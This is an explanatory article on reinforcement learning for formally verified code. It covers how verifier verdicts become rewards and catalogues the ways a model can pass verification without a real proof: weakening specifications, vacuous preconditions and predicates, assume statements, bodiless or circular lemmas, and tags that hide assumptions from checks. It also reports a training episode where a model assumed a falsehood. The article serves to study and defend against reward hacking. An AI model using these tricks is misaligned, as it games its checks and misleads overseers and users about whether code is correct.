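# Specification weakening and assume statements in reinforcement learning for verified code

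## What a program verifier proves and how its verdict becomes a reward

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a written specification, with a machine checking the proof. Testing runs a program on a sample of inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them. Writing proofs is laborious. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, puts the proof at three to ten times the length of the code in many published projects. Researchers therefore use language models to write the proofs, and often the programs as well. Some now train the models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a scoring procedure rewards the successful ones, and each training step makes similar attempts more likely. The score comes from the program verifier, the software that checks the proof.

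A verifier checks a file that the model wrote at least in part. The model can earn the reward by writing a correct program and proving it correct. It can also earn it through specification weakening, which replaces the specification with one that guarantees less, or by inserting an assume statement, which makes the verifier accept a proposition as true without proof. A useless program may also satisfy a specification that was too loose from the start, without any tampering. Which of these a model can do depends on how verifiers work and which parts of the file the model writes.

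### Code in, proof obligations out

Three verifiers appear often in this research. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Verus checks programs in Rust, a language for low-level systems software. F* is a functional language whose types can carry logical conditions. For example, the type `x:int{x >= 0}` contains only the non-negative integers. Programmers give all three the same kinds of input, in different notations.

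The specification, or contract, is the formal statement of what the program must do. It consists mainly of preconditions, which the inputs must satisfy when other code calls the routine, and postconditions, which the routine guarantees when it returns. Dafny and Verus mark these with the keywords `requires` and `ensures`. The implementation is the code that runs. The proof annotations are loop invariants, assertions, termination measures and calls to lemmas, which help the verifier prove that the implementation meets the specification. According to the overview in Verus's guide, its specifications and annotations are "ghost code", which the compiler erases, so they add no run-time overhead.

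The verifier derives proof obligations from this material, logical formulas that it must show valid before it accepts the program. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five kinds: postconditions, preconditions at each call, safety conditions such as array bounds, loop invariants, and termination. One line of source can produce several obligations. According to Dafny's reference manual, each `ensures` clause yields one at every point where the method returns, and each invariant yields one before the loop and another at the end of the loop body. Other obligations arise without any annotation. For example, every array access `a[x]` creates an obligation to prove that `x` lies within the array.

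The verifier then passes the obligations to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. All three verifiers normally use a solver called Z3. As F*'s documentation describes, the tool sends the solver the *negation* of the obligation to check whether any values satisfy it. If the solver returns "unsat", no counterexample exists, so the obligation holds. F*'s *Interfacing with an SMT solver* gives two small examples. The assertion that x·x ≥ 0 for every integer x passes because no integer has a negative square, while the assertion that x·x > 0 fails because x = 0 is a counterexample.

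No algorithm can decide every formula of the kind these tools produce. Z3 relies on incomplete heuristics and some randomness, and according to Dafny's manual, it can miss a proof that exists or search forever. A rejected program may therefore be wrong, or it may be correct but lack hints the solver needs. Acceptance is much more informative, provided that the tool translated the program into logic correctly and the solver has no bugs. F*'s documentation lists both conditions as matters of trust.

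### Linear search, with its proof

Linear search checks each element of an array from the front until it finds the target value. Dafny's tutorial uses it as an example, as do Ma and colleagues. The Dafny version below returns the position of the first match, or the length of the array if there is no match.

```
method Find(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (pos: int)
  ensures 0 <= pos <= a.Length                        // range
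  ensures pos < a.Length ==> a[pos] == key            // match
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < pos ==> a[k] != key    // nothing earlier
{
  pos := 0;
  while pos < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= pos <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < pos ==> a[k] != key
  {
    if a[pos] == key { return; }
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
}
```

The arrow `==>` means "implies", and an implication is true whenever its left side is false. The range clause keeps the result between zero and the array's length. The match clause requires any result below the length to be an index where the key appears. The last clause rules out an occurrence of the key before the returned position. Together, the clauses allow exactly one result for every array and key. `Find` has no preconditions, since it works on any array.

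The two lines marked `invariant` are the proof annotations. A verifier cannot determine in advance how many times a loop will run, so it reasons by induction instead of following the execution. A loop invariant is a statement that is true when the program reaches the loop and remains true after each pass through the body. After the loop ends, the verifier can use only the invariants and the fact that the loop condition is false.

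For `Find` the induction goes as follows. At the start `pos` is 0, which is within range, and no element comes before position 0, so the second invariant holds of an empty stretch of array. For the step, write *p* for the current position and *n* for the array's length. The verifier must show

$$0 \le p < n \;\wedge\; (\forall k.\; 0 \le k < p \Rightarrow a[k] \ne key) \;\wedge\; a[p] \ne key \;\Longrightarrow\; (\forall k.\; 0 \le k < p+1 \Rightarrow a[k] \ne key).$$

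The right-hand side adds only position *p*, which the program has just tested. If the test had found the key, the method would have returned at once. The test would then satisfy the match clause, and the invariant would satisfy the last clause. If the loop ends without finding the key, *p* < *n* is false and the first invariant still gives *p* ≤ *n*, so *p* = *n*. The match clause then holds trivially, and the second invariant covers the entire array. The loop terminates because *n* − *p* decreases on every pass and cannot fall below zero. Dafny infers this measure automatically.

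If the second invariant is deleted, the executable code is unchanged and still correct, but Dafny rejects it with a postcondition error because the verifier has no information after the loop about the elements that the search passed over. Verus' *Devising Loop Invariants* shows the same failure, "postcondition not satisfied", for a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers with no invariants. If the second invariant is restored and the first is deleted, Dafny instead reports a possible index out of range inside the remaining invariant, because no invariant now limits `pos` to at most the array's length and `a[k]` could point past the end.

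Much of the work of verifying a loop is finding an invariant of the right strength. Verus' *Loops and invariants* notes that `true` is usually too weak and `false` too strong. Every loop preserves `true`, but it proves nothing, and no program can establish `false` on reaching the loop. Invariants that are almost right are also common. For example, `pos < a.Length` looks like a natural invariant for `Find`, but the last pass of an unsuccessful search leaves `pos` equal to `a.Length`, so the loop does not preserve it.

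### What "verified" implies

Tan writes the limit of all this as a pair of statements. Let *a* be the submitted file, V(*a*) the verifier's verdict, φ_given the specification that the file contains, and φ_intended the one that the author of the task had in mind. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". Then

$$V(a) = \text{verified} \;\Rightarrow\; a \models \varphi_{\text{given}}, \qquad\text{but}\qquad V(a) = \text{verified} \;\not\Rightarrow\; a \models \varphi_{\text{intended}}.$$

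Even the left-hand statement holds only under the file's assumptions, and a verifier can "prove" anything about a file that assumes a falsehood.

`Find` illustrates the right-hand statement. Without the "nothing earlier" clause in its contract, the single line `pos := a.Length;` can replace the whole body. The program no longer searches for anything, but it still verifies because the result is in range and the match clause applies only to results below the array's length. Dafny's tutorial includes a similar exercise, which gives half of a search contract and hints that one statement is enough to satisfy it. The verifier is correct in such cases, because the program does satisfy the contract in the file.

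In a large program, callers offer some protection against a weakened contract. Dafny and Verus check each routine separately, and a caller can rely only on the routine's contract, not its body. If the contract of `Find` no longer guaranteed the first match, any caller that needed the first match would fail to verify, which would expose the gap. A training task that consists of one method has no callers, so nothing else in the file depends on the strength of its contract.

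### Three tasks, divided by who writes what

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) describes the verifier as a function, v(specification, implementation, proof), that returns 1 or 0. Training tasks differ in how many of these arguments the model supplies, and each additional argument gives the model another way to get a 1 without solving the task.

| Task | The model receives | The model writes | Routes to a false success |
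|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations only | A specification and correct code | Proof annotations | Assume statements and other escape hatches; edits to the specification, if the model returns the whole file |
| Code and annotations | A specification | The implementation and its proof annotations | The same routes, and programs that exploit an underspecified task |
| Specification included | A description in words, or a program in another language | The specification, usually with code and annotations | Escape hatches, and a specification that guarantees little or nothing |

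An escape hatch is any language feature that makes the verifier accept an obligation without proving it. The clearest example is the assume statement. A task is underspecified if its given specification permits programs that don't do what the author intended.

*AutoVerus* (2024) works on the annotations-only task for Rust. In one of its examples, a function that counts digits, the code and contract already exist, and the missing pieces are the loop invariants and two assertions that guide the solver. A weak specification does little damage in this task because it makes the proof easier but leaves the code as correct as it was before. The model can still fake the proof. If it returns the complete file, it can also alter the contract, which has no legitimate purpose in this task but would still earn the reward.

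Annotation repair, as Ma and colleagues call this task, is not necessarily easier than writing code and proof together. They measured a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model before training it themselves. On DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, the model succeeded on 67.4% of annotation tasks and 66.1% of tasks that asked for both code and proof. On SWE-Proof, which pairs fixes to real Python projects with programs to verify, it succeeded on 3.1% of annotation tasks and 56.3% of the combined tasks. Part of the SWE-Proof gap comes from selection, because only the 257 of its 500 programs whose reference proofs contain annotations can serve as annotation tasks. The other 243 can be verified without annotations.

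*Code and annotations.* Here the specification is the only formal statement the model has of what the program is for, so any gap in it becomes a gap in the program. The stripped-down `Find` is an example. A model given the contract without its last clause could submit `pos := a.Length;` and collect full reward without changing the specification or assuming anything, so a check for tampering would not catch it. The amount of specification text that has to be right varies widely between benchmarks. The median specification has 16 lines and two postconditions in DafnyBench, and 117 lines and eight postconditions in SWE-Proof.

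*Specification included.* When the model also writes the specification, there is no original to compare it with, so the check for changes must be replaced by another standard, such as a reference specification that the model does not see. *AlphaVerus* has this problem when it builds its own examples by translating Dafny programs into Verus, because the model writes the new specification along with everything else. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore added filters for trivial or incomplete specifications. Their final evaluation uses human-written specifications, so the system performs the third task when it generates examples and the second when it is evaluated.

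### From verdict to training signal

The simplest verifier reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the file and 0 otherwise. It needs no human grader or learned model of human preferences, and it takes little enough compute to calculate in bulk. Tan's first training run, for example, made about 200,000 calls to Dafny.

Rejection fine-tuning is the most direct way to use such a reward. It samples many attempts from the model, discards those the verifier rejects, and trains the model to imitate the rest by next-word prediction. Repeating the cycle with the improved model is called expert iteration in the theorem-proving literature. SAFE, a system for Verus that Tan describes, works this way and also turns failed attempts into examples of debugging. In the plain version, the model learns nothing from rejected attempts. It learns to imitate every accepted attempt, so a file that passed by assuming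 its conclusion counts as much in training as a real proof, and the model produces more like it in the next round. *AlphaVerus* does no fine-tuning but reuses accepted programs as examples in its prompts, and Aggarwal and colleagues warn of a snowball effect there too.

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning method that both Tan and Ma and colleagues use, learns from failures as well. For each task the model writes a group of *G* attempts, which receive rewards *r*₁ to *r_G*. The advantage of attempt *i* is its distance from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

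$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training then raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of attempts with a negative one. In the form that Tan gives, it maximises the average over attempts of

$$\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} \min\!\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big),$$

where |*y_i*| is the attempt's length in tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) and ρ is the probability of token *t* under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clipping limits how far one update can move the model. Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage. If an attempt passes because of one assume statement among forty honest lines, the method has no means of telling which line earned the reward, and it reinforces them all.

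With a reward of 0 or 1, the size of each advantage depends on how rare success is. If a fraction *p* of the group passes, each success has an advantage of √((1−*p*)/*p*) and each failure has −√(*p*/(1−*p*)). If four of eight pass, each success gets +1 and each failure −1. If only one of eight passes, it gets +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38.

When no attempt in a group passes, every reward equals the group average of zero, so each numerator and the standard deviation are also zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage comes out as zero. An attempt that was one invariant short of a proof therefore gets the same advantage as one that did not compile. (A group in which every attempt passes is equally uninformative, but this is less of a concern.) Groups with no passing attempts are common early in training. Tan's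 model began with an average reward of 0.022 on held-out tasks, so at most 2.2% of its attempts verified. At that rate, at least 84% of groups of eight would contain no success, and more if the successes clustered on a few easy tasks. One refinement of GRPO discards groups with identical rewards and samples others, which saves computation, but the hardest tasks still provide no training signal.

The alternative to a binary reward is partial credit. Tan gave 0.1 to a program that compiled but did not verify, and found that the model drifted towards templates that compiled but proved nothing. Ma and colleagues instead score an attempt by the weighted share of proof obligations it discharges. They count the task's obligations before the attempt begins, so a model cannot raise its share by adding trivial ones, such as the invariant `true`. On DafnyBench, with otherwise matching setups, the binary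 reward raised held-out success on code and annotations from 66.1% to 71.0%, and the graded reward raised it to 93.5%. On annotations alone, the binary reward reached 75.2% and the graded reward 76.7%.

Ma and colleagues attribute the large difference to groups in which every attempt fails. This probably explains part of it, but the overall failure rate can't explain all of it, because the untrained model did about equally well on both tasks. For their explanation to hold, the failures in code generation would have to be concentrated on particular programs that the model almost never gets right.

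Training also reinforces cheating most strongly on those programs. Suppose seven honest attempts at a hard task fail and an eighth passes the verifier by assuming what it should have proved. If the eighth had failed too, the model would have learned nothing from the group. Instead, the cheat receives the +2.65, and training pushes the model away from the honest attempts.

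## What it means to weaken a specification

Researchers need an exact definition of "guarantees less" to catch specification weakening automatically, because a model can alter a contract in many ways. Some changes improve the contract, and some change what the program must do without editing any `ensures` clause.

### An ordering of contracts

Write a contract as a pair (P, Q). The precondition P(x) is a condition on the input *x*, and the postcondition Q(x, y) relates the input to the output *y*. A contract (P′, Q′) is at least as strong as (P, Q) if, for all inputs and outputs,

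$$P(x) \Rightarrow P'(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(x) \wedge Q'(x,y) \Rightarrow Q(x,y).$$

Specification weakening is any change to a contract that breaks the input condition or the output condition. The input condition is that the new contract still covers every input the old one covered. The output condition is that, for those inputs, the new contract still rules out every output the old one ruled out.

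If both conditions hold, any program that meets the new contract also meets the old one. An input that satisfies P also satisfies P′, so the program terminates with an output that satisfies Q′, and P and Q′ together imply Q. The converse also holds, as long as at least one program meets the new contract. If the new contract drops an input that the old one covered, that program could be changed to loop forever on that input and still comply. If the new contract allows an output that the old one ruled out, the program could be changed to return it. So for every weakening, at least one program meets the new contract but not the old one.

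Computer scientists call this relation refinement. In *On the Refinement Calculus*, Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988) say that program B refines program A if B satisfies every specification that A satisfies. They treat a specification as a program too abstract to run, so refinement can also relate two specifications, or a specification and its implementation. *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (2025) restates the idea with sets, where weakening a precondition enlarges one set and strengthening a postcondition shrinks another. Both conditions are logical formulas that a verifier can check, and the training system Re:Form uses such checks as a reward.

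The output condition assumes P because requiring Q′ to imply Q outright can be too strict. Zaremski and Wing (1997), in *Specification Matching of Software Components*, make this stricter requirement in their "plug-in match", which tests whether a library routine can replace the one a programmer asked for. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, use a method `Max` that returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or −1 if the array is empty. An old contract for `Max` might cover only non-empty arrays and guarantee that the result is an element of the array. A new contract could add the empty case and specify −1 for it. The new contract is no worse, but its postcondition doesn't imply the old one, because −1 is not an element of an empty array. Assuming P limits the comparison to the inputs that the old contract covered. The University of Southampton's *Refinement Laws*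 include the same assumption in the rule for strengthening a postcondition.

Refinement theory was built for programmers who want to move up this ordering. A model in training gains by moving down it. According to a theorem in *Theory of Programs* (2015), a program that meets its contract still meets it after someone strengthens the precondition and weakens the postcondition. In principle, then, this kind of edit never costs the model a success. Every program that would have verified before still does, and others join them. (In practice the solver might struggle with the new formulas.)

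### Sorting with less and less of a postcondition

A sorting routine shows how quickly a contract loses its content. In Dafny, a full contract for sorting a sequence of integers needs two clauses:

```
predicate Ordered(s: seq<int>) {
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
}

method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures Ordered(b)                    // ascending
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)    // same elements
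```

A multiset records how often each value occurs, so the last line requires the output to be a permutation of the input. The table gives the shortest wrong body that verifies for each version of the postcondition.

| What the postcondition guarantees | Shortest wrong body | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending, and a permutation of the input | None | |
| Ascending | `b := [];` | Returns an empty sequence |
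| Same length as the input | `b := a;` | Returns the input unsorted |
| Nothing (`ensures true`) | `b := [];` | Returns an empty sequence |

The full contract requires the output to be ascending and a permutation of the input. Only one arrangement of a given collection of integers is ascending, so any program that verifies against this contract sorts correctly, however slowly. Without the permutation clause, a program that returns an empty sequence passes, because an empty sequence has no elements out of order. With `ensures true`, the verifier still checks that the program terminates and stays within array bounds, but it would also accept `b := [2, 1];`, which is neither ascending nor related to the input.

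The contracts in the table are only partially ordered by strength. One that guarantees only order and one that guarantees only length are incomparable, since `b := [];` satisfies just the first and `b := a;` just the second. A contract with both guarantees is stronger than either, but a body that returns as many zeros as the input has elements still satisfies it. Replacing a contract with an incomparable one counts as weakening under the definition. For example, changing ascending order to descending order leaves the contract equally precise, with one permitted output per input, but callers can no longer rely on ascending order.

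These gaps also occur in published benchmarks. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) searches for weak contracts by making small changes to a method's code and checking whether the altered code still verifies. Existing tools missed many cases, so the paper adds nine kinds of change, each aimed at something that contracts tend to leave open. One swaps the first two elements of a collection, which exposes a contract that specifies the contents but not the order. Another overwrites an element, which exposes a contract that specifies only the length. The crudest replaces the whole body with default values. This change exposed the contract of `AddMinimumRungs`, a method that computes how many rungs a ladder needs so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its only postcondition is `result >= 0`, so the body `result := 0;` verifies, even though the original code returns 462 for a ladder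 with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

### Preconditions that exclude the hard inputs

A model can leave both sorting clauses in place and strengthen the precondition instead. A *stronger* precondition makes a *weaker* contract because the program has to work on fewer inputs.

The original `Sort` has no precondition. If a model adds `requires Ordered(a)`, the body `b := a;` verifies against the full postcondition because the input is already sorted. The same body works for `requires |a| <= 1`, which excludes every input that could need sorting. With `requires a == []`, the body can be `b := [];`. The weakest specification uses `requires false`, which no input satisfies. Every proof obligation for the body then has a false premise and is therefore valid, so the body can be `b := [2, 1];` or an endless loop. A reviewer who reads only the `ensures` clauses would still see a complete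 sorting contract.

Most excessive preconditions look more reasonable than that. Huang and colleagues show a version of `Max` with the line `requires a.Length > 0`, which many programmers would write out of habit. But the method has a defined result for empty arrays, which this contract no longer covers. They describe a contract by the set of input-output pairs it admits, which are those where P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y) is true for precondition P and postcondition Q. An empty array makes P false, so the contract admits any output for it, such as 99. The postcondition is also loose. It guarantees only that the result is at least as large as every element, so the contract admits 100 for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5].

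### Changes that leave the clauses alone

The meaning of a contract also depends on definitions elsewhere in the file. `Sort` relies on the predicate `Ordered`. If a model replaces the predicate's body with `true`, the line `ensures Ordered(b)` doesn't change, but only the permutation clause still constrains `b`, so `b := a;` verifies.

A less conspicuous edit keeps the predicate's shape and changes its bounds:

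```
forall i, j :: 0 < i < j < 2 ==> s[i] <= s[j]
```

No two integers satisfy 0 < i < j < 2, so the formula is vacuously true of every sequence. An implication is also vacuously true when its left side never holds. For example, if a contract contains `ensures Valid(a) ==> Ordered(b)`, making `Valid` false everywhere removes the guarantee.

Contracts that rely heavily on helper functions are common in training data. In one of Tan's Dafny tasks, the precondition is `requires ValidInput(n, k, L)`, so changing the body of `ValidInput` to `false` would make the precondition equivalent to `requires false`. In another, about the area of a farm, the main postcondition is `result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, and the formula *ab* − *a* − *b* + 1 appears only inside that function. If a model could replace the formula with 0, it could make the contract require a result of 0.

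A parameter's type can also act as a precondition. Changing a parameter from `int` to `nat`, Dafny's type for non-negative integers, excludes negative inputs without a `requires` clause. Ma and colleagues count such a narrowed type as a change to the specification.

A contract also limits which existing data a method may change, through a `modifies` clause. *Programming Language Features for Refinement* (2016), a paper on refinement in Dafny, notes that shrinking this permission is sound, so enlarging it can weaken a contract. Suppose `Sort` works on arrays and its clauses compare the elements of `b` with those of `a`. In a Dafny postcondition, `a[..]` means the contents of `a` when the method returns. If a model adds `modifies a`, the method can overwrite the whole input with zeros and return that same array. The output is then ascending, and it has the same elements as `a` because it is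 the same array. Writing `old(a[..])`, which means the contents when the method starts, would prevent this.

The remaining route gives up termination. Dafny normally requires a proof that every method finishes, but the clause `decreases *` permits a method to run forever. With it, this program verifies:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures Ordered(b)
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
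  decreases *
{
  while true decreases * { }
}
```

After a loop, the verifier assumes that the loop condition is false. Here the condition is `true`, so that assumption is a contradiction, and both postconditions follow from it. The conclusion is sound in a narrow sense, because the method never returns a wrong answer.

Total correctness means that a program terminates with a right answer, while partial correctness means only that any answer it gives is right. Morgan and colleagues define a specification by total correctness, so an endless loop meets only contracts whose precondition is never true. Zaremski and Wing interpret contracts on the assumption that the function terminates, so an endless loop meets all of them. Switching from total to partial correctness changes neither P nor Q, so the ordering of P and Q does not reflect the switch. Comparing two contracts therefore also requires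 comparing their termination requirements and `modifies` permissions.

### Vacuity

Several of these tricks produce a statement that is true only because it applies to nothing. Engineers met this problem earlier in model checking, which examines every reachable state of a hardware or software design to test whether a formula about its behaviour holds. For example, "every request eventually receives a grant" holds in a design that never issues a request. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the name "antecedent failure" to work by Beatty and Bryant in 1994. It calls the problem a major one in practical use of model checking, because a design can pass the check without doing what its engineers intended.

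A common test for vacuity replaces part of the formula with something arbitrary and checks whether the result changes. In the request example, "receives a grant" could become "is denied" and the formula would still hold. The range 0 < i < j < 2 fails the same test because replacing `s[i] <= s[j]` with `false` has no effect.

A more direct way to check for contradictory assumptions is to ask a program verifier to prove `false`. As one step in certifying a contract, Silva and colleagues append `assert false` to a small test program that assumes the method's precondition. If Dafny proves the assertion, the assumptions contradict each other, and the researchers reject the certificate. A failed proof doesn't show that the precondition is satisfiable, because the solver may have missed a contradiction.

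Vacuity and weakness are different faults. The clause `result >= 0` isn't vacuous, because it rules out −1, so a vacuity check would pass it. Some vacuities are also harmless. In the linear search from the previous section, the clause `pos < a.Length ==> a[pos] == key` has a false left side whenever the key is absent, as its author intended. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues make the same point about model checking: studies report that users don't regard every vacuity found in real applications as a problem.

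### Intended freedom, mistakes and impossible demands

Silva and colleagues classify a contract by counting the outputs it allows for each input that satisfies the precondition. A contract is *strong* if it allows exactly one output for every such input, and *weak* if it allows more than one for some such input. It is *infeasible* if it allows no output for some such input, and *vacuous* if no input satisfies the precondition. This method is very useful when there is no original contract to compare against, but the count doesn't show whether a contract is weak by mistake or on purpose.

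Some contracts are meant to allow more than one answer. A lookup routine might be free to return any position where the key occurs, so that the programmer can use binary search, which stops at whichever match it reaches. If a key can occur twice, this contract is weak by the count. Silva and colleagues allow for such cases by excluding programs with random outputs and by treating a weak label as proof of a missing requirement only for tasks with a single intended answer. Under the ordering, the lookup contract is a problem only if it replaced a stricter one, such as one that requires the first match. *Programming Language Features for Refinement* presents loose contracts as a stage of design. In its example, one module specifies a method `Max` weakly, and a later module adds the guarantee that the result is one of the inputs.

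Corrections are harder to handle. Suppose the author of `Sort` wrote the comparison in `Ordered` the wrong way round, so that the contract requires descending order although the task description asks for ascending. A model that fixes the comparison has weakened the contract by the definition above, since the new contract permits an output that the old one ruled out. So has a model that reverses a correct comparison. Distinguishing the two edits requires comparing both versions with the contract the author meant to write. A training environment has only the written contract, so it has to treat the edits alike. A model that notices a mistake can report it instead of editing the contract, because the edited file wouldn't show whether the change was a correction or a cheat.

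Impossible contracts are at the top of the ordering. Morgan and colleagues call the specification with precondition `true` and postcondition `false` a "miracle". It refines every program, and no executable program can implement it. More generally, they call a specification feasible if every input that satisfies the precondition has some output that satisfies the postcondition. Strength alone would therefore be a bad objective for a model that writes contracts, since `ensures false` would get the highest score. Requiring a verified implementation rules out that contract, provided the implementation contains no escape hatch such as `assume` and the precondition is satisfiable.

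When a *given* contract is infeasible, no honest solution exists. Suppose some input satisfies P but has no output that satisfies Q. Any contract at least as strong must also accept that input and allow only outputs that satisfy Q, so it is infeasible too. Every feasible contract is therefore a weakening of the infeasible one. A model given an infeasible contract can give up, weaken the contract or assume something false, and Ma and colleagues report a training episode in which the model made an assumption.

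In the opposite case, a contract permits almost anything and nothing indicates what its author wanted. For example, a method named `solve` might guarantee only `result >= 0`. If the file contains nothing else, returning 0 is a correct solution and there is no basis for calling the contract weak. The complaint about `AddMinimumRungs` depends on its name, the problem it came from and the original code, all of which are outside the contract.

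### The choice of reference

Weakening is therefore always relative to a reference outside the contract being examined. If a task supplies no original contract, the reference could be something such as a hidden specification, a description in words or an existing program, and these can conflict.

The choice of comparison matters for IronFleet, a distributed system written and verified in Dafny. Silva and colleagues recount an earlier study in which Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet's specification, which did not require the system to execute each request exactly once, although the implementation did so. Fonseca's team used a small patch to disable the code that removes duplicate requests, and the system still verified. A comparison with the original specification would have found no weakening, because nobody had edited it. The specification was weak compared with the implementation,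 and presumably with what the designers wanted.

Using the implementation as the reference can build its bugs into the contract. Huang and colleagues call a contract complete if it admits only behaviour that the program can produce, and they state that this measures agreement with the code rather than with anyone's intent. If `Max` had a bug and returned 0 for every array, the complete contract would guarantee that result, and the contract the programmer intended would fail to verify.

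## Assume statements, axioms and unproven lemmas

A model can leave a specification unchanged but use an assume statement, axiom or unproven lemma to avoid proving that the code satisfies it. If the assumed fact is false, an incorrect program can pass verification, however strong the specification is.

### What an assumption does to a proof

A verifier can derive its proof obligations by working backwards from the postcondition. For a statement S and a condition Q, the *weakest precondition* wp(S, Q) is the least that must hold before S for the verifier to conclude Q afterwards. The rules for `assert` and `assume` differ in one symbol:

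$$wp(\texttt{assert } P,\; Q) = P \wedge Q, \qquad wp(\texttt{assume } P,\; Q) = P \Rightarrow Q.$$

The verifier must prove an asserted condition P, but it can use an assumed P to prove the rest of the program even if P is false. For an assignment `b := e` and a postcondition Q, the weakest precondition is Q with *e* substituted for *b*.

Here is the full sorting contract from the previous section, with a body that doesn't sort:

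```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures Ordered(b)
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
{
  assume false;
  b := [];
}
```

Working backwards, the assignment turns the postcondition into a claim about the empty sequence: it is in order, and it has the same elements as `a`. The first half is true, but the second is false for every non-empty input, so Dafny would reject the method if the body were `b := [];` alone. The assume statement puts `false` in front of the claim:

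$$\text{false} \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\text{Ordered}([\,]) \,\wedge\, \text{multiset}([\,]) = \text{multiset}(a)\big).$$

The assume statement makes the proof obligation vacuously true, so the verifier has nothing left to prove. The statement has no effect at run time, and `Sort` returns an empty sequence for [3, 1, 2].

Every other obligation after the line disappears in the same way, including array bounds, loop invariants and the preconditions of later calls. Obligations before the line remain, so `assert P; assume false;` has the weakest precondition P ∧ (false ⇒ Q), which simplifies to P. An `assume false` inside one branch of an `if` removes only the later obligations on paths through that branch, so a model can prove the easy cases and use `assume false` to skip the hard one.

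The assumption need not be contradictory. With `assume a == [];` the same body verifies, because an empty sequence has the same elements as an empty input. The `assert false` test from the previous section would not detect this, since some inputs satisfy the assumption. For the body, this line is equivalent to the precondition `requires a == []`, but nobody has to prove it, whereas a precondition appears in the contract and must be proved by every caller.

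A failed assertion can have a similar effect. According to Dafny's manual, the verifier reports the failure and then treats the assertion as true for the rest of the code. This keeps one mistake from producing a long list of errors, but it also lets `assert false` discharge every obligation after it while causing only a single error. The file still fails under a binary reward, but a reward for the share of obligations discharged would need to withhold credit for whatever follows the failed assertion.

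### Lemmas without proofs

In these languages a lemma is a routine whose contract is the statement and whose body is the proof. When a program calls a lemma, the verifier checks the lemma's precondition and then adds its postcondition to the known facts. If the lemma has precondition P_L and postcondition Q_L, then

$$wp(\texttt{call } L,\; Q) = P_L \wedge (Q_L \Rightarrow Q).$$

The second part has the same form as the rule for `assume`. It is sound as long as someone has proved the lemma, but Dafny also accepts a lemma that has no body:

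```
lemma SameElements(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>)
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)

method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures Ordered(b)
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
{
  b := [];
  SameElements(a, b);
}
```

The lemma `SameElements` states that any two sequences have the same elements. `Sort` calls it on the input and the empty sequence, and the postcondition follows. The body of `Sort` contains no assume statement, and the lemma could be in another file, among dozens of genuine ones. Calling `SameElements([1], [])` yields a contradiction, so any method in the program can use the lemma to prove anything.

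According to Dafny's manual, the verifier silently accepts constructs without bodies, while the compiler flags them. A training environment that runs only the verifier would not flag them.

A lemma can have a body and still prove nothing. Verus' *Recursive exec and proof functions, proofs by induction* gives the shortest example:

```
proof fn circular_reasoning()
  ensures false,
{
  circular_reasoning();
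}
```

The verifier checks each routine using the contracts of the routines it calls. If a lemma with the postcondition `false` calls itself, the call therefore supplies `false`, which is what the lemma has to prove. Verus rejects this lemma only because the recursion never ends.

The check can't simply forbid lemmas from calling themselves, because these languages use such calls to express induction. The same chapter proves that the triangle numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, ...) never decrease. Its lemma for a number *j* calls itself on a smaller number, *j* − 1, whereas nothing gets smaller in `circular_reasoning`. The lemma declares *j* as its termination measure, so the chain of calls has to reach 0, where the claim is obvious.

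Definitions need the same protection. Verus' *Recursive functions, decreases, fuel* gives the example of a function defined by `bogus(i) = bogus(i) + 1`. If Verus accepted the definition, `bogus(3)` would equal itself plus one, so 0 would equal 1. F* prevents this by requiring the measure to decrease at each recursive call, in an order with no infinite descending chains, as F*'s *Proofs of termination* explains. Several lemmas can also cite one another in a circle. Dafny therefore works out which routines can call one another and requires a measure for every one that might be recursive.

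Executable code can safely be exempt from termination checking. Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* describes an attribute that switches the check off for executable functions, but proofs and logical definitions must always terminate. An executable function that loops forever never returns, so the program never reaches the code that relies on its result. The compiler erases proofs, however, so a program with a circular proof keeps running and relies on an unproven fact.

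### The constructs in three languages

Dafny, Verus and F* all have several escape hatches, with different names and somewhat different effects.

| Purpose | Dafny | Verus | F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a fact at one point | `assume P;` | `assume(P)` | `assume (P)` |
| Give up on the rest of a proof | `assume false;` | `admit()` | `admit ()` |
| State a lemma without proof | A lemma with no body | A proof function marked `external_body` | `assume val` |
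| Trust the contract of executable code | A method marked `{:extern}` | `external_body` or `assume_specification` | `assume val` |
| Switch off checking | `{:verify false}` | `external`, which hides an item from Verus | The option `--admit_smt_queries true` |

Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians use, has a counterpart to `admit` called `sorry`.

Dafny warns about every assume statement unless it carries the attribute `{:axiom}`. The manual describes the attribute as a way for users to take responsibility for the assumed fact. A model can also add the attribute, so an environment that checked only for warnings would miss the assumption.

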